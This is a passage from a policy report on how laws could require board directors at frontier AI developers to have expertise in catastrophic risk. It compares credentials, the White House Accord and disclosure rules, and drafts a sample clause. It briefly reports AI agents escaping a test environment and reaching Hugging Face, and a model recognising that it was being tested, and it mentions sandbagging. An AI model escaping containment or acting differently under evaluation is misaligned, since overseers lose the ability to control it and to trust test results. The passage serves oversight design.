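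Supporters, including NACD and ISC2, said investors needed the information to judge a company's defences and vote on its directors. ISC2, which runs the CISSP certification, wanted only people with a professional certification to be called experts, and suggested which certifications should count. A legislator who proposes an AI expertise rule would probably get similar letters from sellers of AI credentials.

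Opponents said directors needed broad skills in overseeing risk, and that cybersecurity wasn't different enough from other risks to need its own expert. They predicted that disclosure would push companies to recruit from a small pool of specialists, perhaps with money better spent on defences. Some feared that hackers or foreign governments would target the named directors.

The SEC dropped the proposal in 2023. It accepted that managers design and run effective cybersecurity, and that directors with broad skills often oversee it well without specialist knowledge. It also agreed that board expertise may not matter to investors in every company. Companies must instead describe how the board oversees cybersecurity risk and what relevant expertise the responsible managers have.

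Many companies mention cybersecurity expertise in their disclosures anyway. *What's Next for Director Cyber Expertise?* (2023) reports that 61% of the companies in an EY review named cybersecurity as expertise they sought on their boards, though this doesn't show that their directors had it.

Some of these objections would be weaker against a rule that covered only frontier developers. A handful of companies would need far fewer specialists than the whole US stock market, and all of them would need directors who can question a dangerous-capability test. The argument for generalists is harder to answer. Staff run the tests at frontier developers too, and a director with broad experience may be better than a specialist at noticing that a manager is avoiding a question. But the director still has to know enough to recognise what the manager left out. The SEC also didn't have to consider a risk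 that would mostly harm people who are neither shareholders nor customers.

### What share prices show about expert directors

The clearest evidence here on expert directors comes from accounting. *Does the Market Value Financial Expertise on Audit Committees* (Defond, Hann and Hu, 2005) examined 702 appointments of outside directors to audit committees before the Sarbanes-Oxley rules took effect. It measured each company's abnormal return, the part of the share price movement that the wider market doesn't explain, over the three days around the announcement. For example, if a company's shares normally move in line with the market but rise by 1.5% when the market rises by 1%, the abnormal return is half a percentage point.

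Share prices reacted positively when the new audit committee member was an accounting expert. They didn't react to experts in other areas of finance, who also qualify under the SEC's looser definition. The gains were concentrated in companies that already had relatively strong governance. *Market reaction to voluntary announcements of audit committee* (2004), an earlier study of 136 appointments between 1990 and 2001, mostly at small companies, also found a positive reaction to financial expertise.

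Both studies cover companies that chose to appoint these directors. A company that volunteers for closer scrutiny may differ from one that is required to recruit an expert, so the results don't show that a mandate works. The studies also measure what investors expected, not whether the accounts improved. For catastrophic risk, share prices would be as poor a measure as return on equity, because a faster launch can raise both.

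The difference between the two kinds of expert still suggests that rules should define expertise carefully. A rule that counts anyone with "AI experience" as an expert could admit a former software executive who has never read a dangerous-capability evaluation. If expertise helps mainly where governance is already good, as Defond and colleagues suggest, a single AI expert may achieve little on a board that can't get its testers' full reports.

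### What carries over to AI

Accounting experts were relatively easy to define because accounting already had shared principles, audited accounts and a large profession. Hong Kong relies on the same foundations in a separate rule that requires at least one independent director to have professional qualifications or expertise in accounting or financial management. HKEX accepts accountancy qualifications from recognised bodies abroad but generally won't count someone whose only relevant experience is serving on an audit committee. No AI profession is old or uniform enough for a regulator to rely on in this way.

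The SEC's five attributes show which parts of the accounting model would transfer. The AI versions below are illustrations.

| Accounting attribute | Nearest equivalent at a frontier developer | Does it transfer? |
|---|---|---|
| Understands accounting principles and accounts | Understands capability tests and safety frameworks | Partly: each company writes its own framework |
| Can assess estimates and reserves | Can judge what a longer or harder test might have found | Poorly: experts disagree about how much testing is enough |
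| Has worked on comparably complex accounts | Has run, audited or analysed tests of frontier models | Poorly: few people have |
| Understands internal controls | Knows who can stop a launch and how results reach the board | Well |
| Understands the audit committee's job | Understands the job of the committee that oversees safety | Well |

An Indian-style test would work poorly for the first two rows. An examiner can mark a question about how many independent directors a listed company needs because the law gives the answer, but there is no agreed answer to whether two days of testing are enough before a release. A test limited to questions with agreed answers would leave out much of what a director has to judge. It could still check whether directors know basic facts, such as what a safety framework is or that models can recognise when they are being tested.

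The Malaysian, Hong Kong and US rules also apply only to companies that list their shares or report to the regulator. They would not cover a privately held developer, no matter how dangerous its models were.

The shortage of experienced people may be the hardest problem. The SEC faced it on a smaller scale when commenters warned that, in industries with specialised accounting, such as insurance, nearly every qualified candidate might have ties to a competitor. It responded by accepting a general ability to assess accounting estimates, which was still a meaningful requirement because accountants in every industry share the same basic training. If a rule for frontier developers required direct experience of testing frontier models, boards would have to choose mostly among people who have worked for the company, its rivals or the few outside evaluators. If the rule accepted "other relevant experience"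 instead, a board could name almost any technology executive as its expert.

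## Writing a director requirement around an existing credential

The laws and agreements that cover frontier developers in December 2026 don't require directors to hold an AI credential. They assign boards tasks and let each company choose who does them. A legislator might hope to avoid arguing over who counts as an AI expert by requiring a credential, because its issuer has already decided what holders must know.

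### What developers' boards must do now

On 29 September 2026 Donald Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of two pages. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks explain in *AISN #83* (2026). Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the accord's four layers:

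- internal controls that monitor what models can do, and their alignment, during training and deployment
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an external auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls independently
- an independent committee of the board

The committee must "oversee and receive reports from the teams operating the controls", according to the text in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). It also hears from the internal and external auditors and makes sure the company fixes the problems they find.

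The controls have to cover cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats, and models that hack into systems in unintended ways. The committee's reports should therefore cover at least subjects 1, 2 and 4 on the coverage checklist. The committee's members must be independent, but no knowledge requirement appears in that clause or in the news reports of the accord.

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates the companies agreed with the White House in December. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a committee could hold its first meeting before it has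 an audit report to discuss.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". It creates no legal duties but leaves room for them. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, quote a line about later turning the steps "into laws and regulations". If Congress did that, the words "independent committee" would be the obvious place to add a qualification requirement. A well-qualified committee would still face the race between developers, so some critics would consider the requirement beside the point. Alex Pascal, who directs the Berkman Klein Center, told Rugaber and colleagues that only legal liability, regulation and a change in that race would reduce the risks.

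Other laws and proposals also do not set qualifications for directors. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, but its main measures concern testing and pacing models.

| Text | What it asks for | Qualification for directors |
|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | An independent board committee that receives reports and sees that problems are fixed | None mentioned |
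| California's SB 53 | A published description of internal governance | None |
| New York's RAISE Act | A published safety framework and incident reports | None |
| EU Code of Practice | Oversight of systemic risk by a board committee or another suitable independent body | None |
| Amodei's proposals | Risk assessments, outside testing, and government power to block risky training | None among the main measures |

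The EU Code gives examples of suitable qualifications for the people who test models, such as a relevant PhD or three years of applied experience, but it has no similar list for the people who must decide whether the tests were good enough.

The accord also has a gap on the auditors' side. Avani Desai runs Schellman, which certified Anthropic's AI management system. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who qualifies as an assessor or what independence requires, so two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. Board committees have the same problem, because a company could keep its promise by appointing either three people who have spent years testing models or three retired retailers.

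### Which credentials fail, and why

A legislator trying to fill that gap could choose from these credentials. "Not stated" means the provider's published material has no rule on the point.

| Credential | Coverage score (subjects named) | Level tested | Independence of issuer | Renewal | Withdrawal | Written for directors? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAPP: AIGP | 8 (0) | Mostly recall and application | Separate exam writers; no outside accreditation | Two years | For unpaid fees or missing credits | No |
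| PECB: ISO/IEC 42001 Lead Auditor | 6 (0) | Judgement, but about audits | Also sells training; scope of accreditation needs checking | Three years | Yes | No |
| BSI: ISO/IEC 42001 Lead Auditor | 5 (0) | Exam on auditing | Teaches and tests | Not stated | Not stated | No |
| ISACA: AAIR, AAIA, AAISM | 8, 7, 8 (0) | Professional tasks; mostly evaluation in AAIA | Sets the exams and sells preparation material | Three years for AAISM | For breaches of ethics | No |
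| GARP: Risk and AI | 8 (0) | Mostly explanation | Sets both curriculum and exam | None | Not stated | No |
| NACD certificate | 8 (0) | Final exam, level not stated | Teaches and tests | Not stated | Not stated | Yes |
| INSEAD | 7 (0) | No exam | No outside assessor | Not stated | Not stated | Yes |
| AICD and University of Sydney | 5 (0) | Optional project | No outside assessor | Not stated | Not stated | Yes |
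| Governance Institute of Australia | 7 (0) | Quiz, unlimited attempts | Teaches and tests | Not stated | Not stated | Mainly for their support staff |
| Cambridge | 7 (1) | No exam | No outside assessor | Not stated | Not stated | Yes |
| BlueDot: *Frontier AI Governance* | 13 (5) | No graded test | No outside assessor | Not stated | Not stated | No |
| BlueDot: *AGI Strategy* | 10 (3) | No graded test | No outside assessor | Not stated | Not stated | No |
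| Center for AI Safety | 10 (2) | Ungraded project | No outside assessor | Not stated | Not stated | No |

Suppose a director requirement accepts a credential only if its outline names at least four of the eight subjects and its holders had to pass a supervised exam. The AIGP, PECB's certification, ISACA's three credentials and GARP's certificate require a supervised exam, but their outlines name too few of the subjects. *Frontier AI Governance* lacks only the supervised exam. The rest meet neither condition, though NACD's credential comes closer than most to meeting the second because it has a final exam and limits the number of attempts.

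The threshold of four is arbitrary, but changing it doesn't help, because no credential both has a test and names any of the eight subjects. The most likely exception is GARP's, if existential risk counts as a named subject, though the exam may never include a question on it.

If a legislator required two credentials, such as the AIGP and *Frontier AI Governance*, the IAPP would test directors on impact assessments and vendor contracts, but nobody would test what they had learned about dangerous models. Together the two credentials would take about 70 hours and cost at most $799, which is cheap for director training.

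### Naming one credential or approving several

A rule that every member of the safety committee must hold the AIGP would be short and easy to check, but it would let a private association change what the law requires. The IAPP, which owns the exam, cut a whole domain from it in February 2025. If a statute had required the AIGP, that cut would have changed a legal requirement without any legislator voting on it. A statute could avoid this by naming a particular version of the exam, but only until the IAPP stops offering that version.

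An approved list is more flexible. A regulator could accept any credential that has a supervised exam, a published blueprint naming at least six of the eight subjects, examiners who don't teach the course, and a new assessment at each renewal. Issuers would have a reason to improve their exams, and the regulator could remove any credential whose standards fell.

That list would be empty today, which is awkward for a regulator with an approaching deadline, and the easy way to fill it is to relax the criteria. Candidates would then tend to pick the easiest credential on the list, so an issuer that made its exam harder would lose customers.

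Someone also has to maintain the list. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, may allow industry leaders to set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. If this body maintained the list, it could draw on people who run capability tests for a living, which few regulators can do. But developers would then choose the qualification for the directors who supervise them. In that case, a regulator should at least have to approve each entry.

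### Requiring disclosure only

A disclosure rule avoids credentials altogether. For each checklist subject, the company would name the directors who can question management about it and give the evidence. Compare two invented statements:

- "Our directors bring extensive experience of AI and emerging technology."
- "One of our five committee members has run tests for dangerous capabilities, at an outside laboratory from 2023 to 2025. No member has experience of protecting model weights. The committee pays its own adviser on that subject."

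The second statement is useful because it discloses a weakness. An investor can ask when the company will fill the gap, and a journalist can ask the adviser's name. Only five to eight companies face SB 53's heaviest duties, so outsiders could realistically read every statement.

A disclosure rule is the cheapest option and the quickest to start, and it wouldn't exclude a good candidate who lacks a certificate. Its weakness is that a company could comply by reporting that none of its directors has relevant expertise. Shareholders who objected could sell their shares, but the people most exposed to a catastrophe mostly own none.

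A rule in securities law would not cover a developer that stays private. California could instead require the statement in the safety framework, as part of its description of internal governance. A large developer that promised a qualified committee but did not keep its seats filled could then face a penalty for breaking its own framework.

### Adding a module or commissioning an exam

An existing certifier could add frontier risk to its exam. It already has test centres, identity checks and people who know how to write questions, so this might take months rather than years.

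A catastrophic-risk module added to the AIGP would need its own pass mark, because a candidate could otherwise guess at every question in it and still pass the exam. Suppose the IAPP added 15 four-option questions on catastrophic risk to the 85 scored ones, and the pass mark were 70 out of 100 (the real one is undisclosed). A candidate who guessed at all 15 would get about four right and would need 66 of the other 85, or 78%, which a well-prepared compliance officer could manage.

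Most AIGP candidates also don't need the subject, so the module would probably have to be optional, like the specialist endorsements that Brundage and colleagues propose for auditors. But too few directors might then take it to test the questions properly. If each of eight companies has a safety committee of five, only 40 directors need the qualification, and certifiers find bad questions partly by looking at how hundreds of people answer them. Letting auditors, regulators and evaluators' staff take the same module would help, although it would then become less specific to a director's job.

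With only 40 directors to test, a new exam could practically be oral. Two examiners could give each director a launch paper and time to read it, then play the chief executive and the head of testing. They would see whether the director keeps asking questions after the first smooth answer. If each examiner spent three hours on each candidate, testing all 40 would take 240 hours of examiners' time.

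Qualified examiners would be hard to find, because they need to understand dangerous-capability tests without depending on developers for income. Experts also disagree about many of the decisions a director would face, so examiners could mark candidates on their reasoning rather than how they vote. A candidate who approves a launch, says what evidence would change her mind and sets a condition on internal use might deserve a higher mark than one who refuses but can't explain why.

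### Requiring competence of the whole board

The eight subjects range from virology to incident-reporting law, and few people know them all. A rule could let a board divide them among its members. The company could then appoint a weapons expert with no financial background and an accountant unfamiliar with sandbagging, and expect them to learn from each other.

The SEC rejected this approach for financial experts and required one person to have all five attributes. It had a point, because knowledge divided among directors is easily lost. The one member who understands security may be ill on the day of a vote. The others may also defer to the weapons expert on every question about weapons, so that the committee relies on one person's judgment. A rule for the whole board therefore has to cover absences, and it works better if every member can follow the basics of all eight subjects.

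Every committee should have a budget for its own advisers, who can be replaced as the science changes and don't each need a board seat. There is a reasonable case for relying on advisers instead of requiring directors to have the knowledge themselves. But directors still have to know enough to decide when to call an adviser, and what to do when the adviser and the head of testing disagree.

### A sample clause and three candidates

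The strongest version combines competence across the committee with disclosure, and treats certificates as evidence only of what their issuers test. An illustrative clause might read:

> 1. A large frontier developer must have a board committee on catastrophic risk. No member may work for the developer, or for anyone it pays to test its models.
> 2. For each subject in the Schedule, an independent assessor must have found, within the past 12 months, that at least one member can question the evidence and justify a decision.
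> 3. The committee must not approve the release or extensive internal use of a new model unless the members present cover every subject.
> 4. An assessor may rely on a certificate only for subjects that its published outline lists and its issuer tests under supervision.
> 5. The developer must publish each member's name, subjects and date of assessment.

The Schedule would contain the eight checklist subjects. Three invented candidates show how the clause would work. The assessor gives each a launch paper with several faults. Staff used the model internally for four months before anyone tested it for dangerous capabilities. The model sometimes wrote that it was probably being tested. About 900 employees can copy the weights. The company reported a critical safety incident after 24 days, and the risk estimate counts only the company's own losses.

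One candidate holds the AIGP and runs compliance for a retailer. Her certificate does not count under paragraph 4 because the AIGP outline names none of the subjects. She covers subject 7 by immediately noticing that 24 days exceeds the 15 that SB 53 allows. She accepts the test results because the right people signed them.

A safety researcher with no certificate has spent five years running tests at an outside evaluator. He finds the four months of untested use and asks for every transcript in which the model mentioned a test. He covers subjects 1 to 5. He isn't concerned about the 900 employees with access, because everyone at his own workplace has access to everything. His employer also tests models for this developer, so he can't join the committee until he leaves his job.

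The last candidate has been a bank director for twenty years and holds the NACD certificate, which also doesn't count under paragraph 4. She asks who would bear the losses that the estimate leaves out, who has the authority to stop the launch, and whether that person's bonus depends on the launch. She covers subjects 5 and 8, but doesn't see why it matters that the model recognised the test.

| Rule | AIGP holder | Safety researcher | Bank director |
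|---|---|---|---|
| Members must hold the AIGP | Eligible | Not eligible | Not eligible |
| Approved list with the AIGP and NACD's certificate | Eligible | Not eligible | Eligible |
| Disclosure only | Eligible | Eligible | Eligible |
| Sample clause | Eligible; covers 7 | Eligible after leaving his job; covers 1 to 5 | Eligible; covers 5 and 8 |

Both rules that depend on today's certificates exclude the only candidate who can interpret a dangerous-capability test. Under the sample clause, all three candidates could serve, but they couldn't approve a release because none of them covers subject 6. They would have to add a security specialist, or one of them would have to study the subject and be reassessed.

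The trial also shows two weaknesses in the clause. Four of the eight subjects depend on the researcher alone, so nobody else on the committee can catch his mistakes on them. A later version might require two members for each subject. Paragraph 2 also relies on an independent assessor who doesn't yet exist. A legislator could bring paragraph 5 into force at once, with companies describing their directors' experience in their own words, and delay paragraphs 2 and 3 until a regulator has appointed and tested assessors.

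### How quickly an exam goes out of date

The clause's 12-month limit is stricter than the two or three years that most certifiers allow. The AIGP's dates show why, as the IAPP approved the current blueprint on 9 September 2025.

| Date | Event | Age of the blueprint |
|---|---|---|
| 29 September 2025 | California's governor signs SB 53 | 20 days |
| 2 February 2026 | The IAPP starts to examine candidates on the blueprint | Nearly 5 months |
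| July 2026 | OpenAI's agents have escaped a test environment and reached Hugging Face | About 10 months |
| 29 September 2026 | Six companies sign the White House Accord | Over 12 months |
| 10 November 2026 | Anthropic says it has met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress | 14 months |
| 5 December 2026 | A candidate passes the exam | Nearly 15 months |
| 5 December 2028 | That candidate's first term ends | Nearly 39 months |

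Anthropic based its statement more on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress than on what its current models had done. Even so, a director at any frontier developer should now be asking how much of the research AI is doing and who reviews it. These questions belong to subject 3, where the AIGP's single point has the weakest support.

A candidate who passes in December 2026 can renew in 2028 without another exam, and this delay becomes a bigger problem if AI speeds up research. At double the speed, 15 months would bring as much change as 30 months did before.

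Certifiers have good reasons to update their exams slowly. They need time to consult practitioners and to write and test questions, and an exam that changed every month would be unfair to people who had studied for it. Much of what a director needs to know also changes slowly. The arithmetic of rare disasters will be the same in 2028, and directors will still need to know who can stop a launch. Subjects 3, 4 and 7 go out of date fastest because they depend on what models can do and what the law requires.

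An assessor could therefore keep a stable core and write a new launch paper every six months from recent incidents. To cover sudden changes, members could also have to return for assessment within 60 days of their company announcing that it has reached a threshold in its own safety framework. Anthropic's announcement of 10 November would have set a deadline of 9 January 2027, about three weeks before its board committee's target date for meeting under the accord.

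### What could go wrong under any of these rules

Once a seat on a board depends on an exam, training companies will teach whatever the examiners ask. If last year's launch paper described a two-day test, this year's candidates will all complain that the test is too short, even if their paper describes a three-month test. One sign of this is that candidates get better at spotting familiar faults but not new ones. The remedy is to keep the papers secret, change the faults every time, and occasionally include a paper in which the company has done its job properly, to identify candidates who have only learned to raise objections.

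Issuers have money at stake in the wording of the rule. Desai makes a sound case for accredited assessors and conflict-of-interest disclosures, but also runs a company that sells accredited assessments, as *Fortune* states beside the article. Sellers of director credentials are in the same position. A legislator should look closely at any submission that recommends criteria only the sender's product meets. After the rule takes effect, warning signs include a pass rate close to 100% and an exam open only to people who buy the issuer's course. A regulator can require issuers to publish their pass rates and bar examiners from selling courses. It can also own the exam blueprint, so that it can give the contract to another examiner.

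A requirement also shrinks the pool of candidates, as the researcher's case shows. If it shrinks the pool too much, seats will stay empty for months, the same few people will sit on rival boards, and companies will ask for exemptions. On a board of ten, applying the requirement only to the committee would halve the number of qualified directors needed. Public money could also pay for biosecurity researchers, nuclear safety inspectors and former intelligence officials to learn the rest of the syllabus, since they already know one part of it and don't depend on developers for work.

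False assurance is harder to spot because everything appears to be in order. A company might announce in February 2027 that its independent committee has met, that every member holds a certificate in AI governance, and that an external auditor is in place. All of that could be true even if the committee has never asked to see a test result. The minutes can contain signs of this, such as management answering a question about a model by citing someone's qualification, or the committee approving every paper for a year without asking for a change. An external auditor should therefore review the minutes as well as management's controls, and report how often directors asked for more evidence, what they received, and whether the company ever delayed a launch until they had it.
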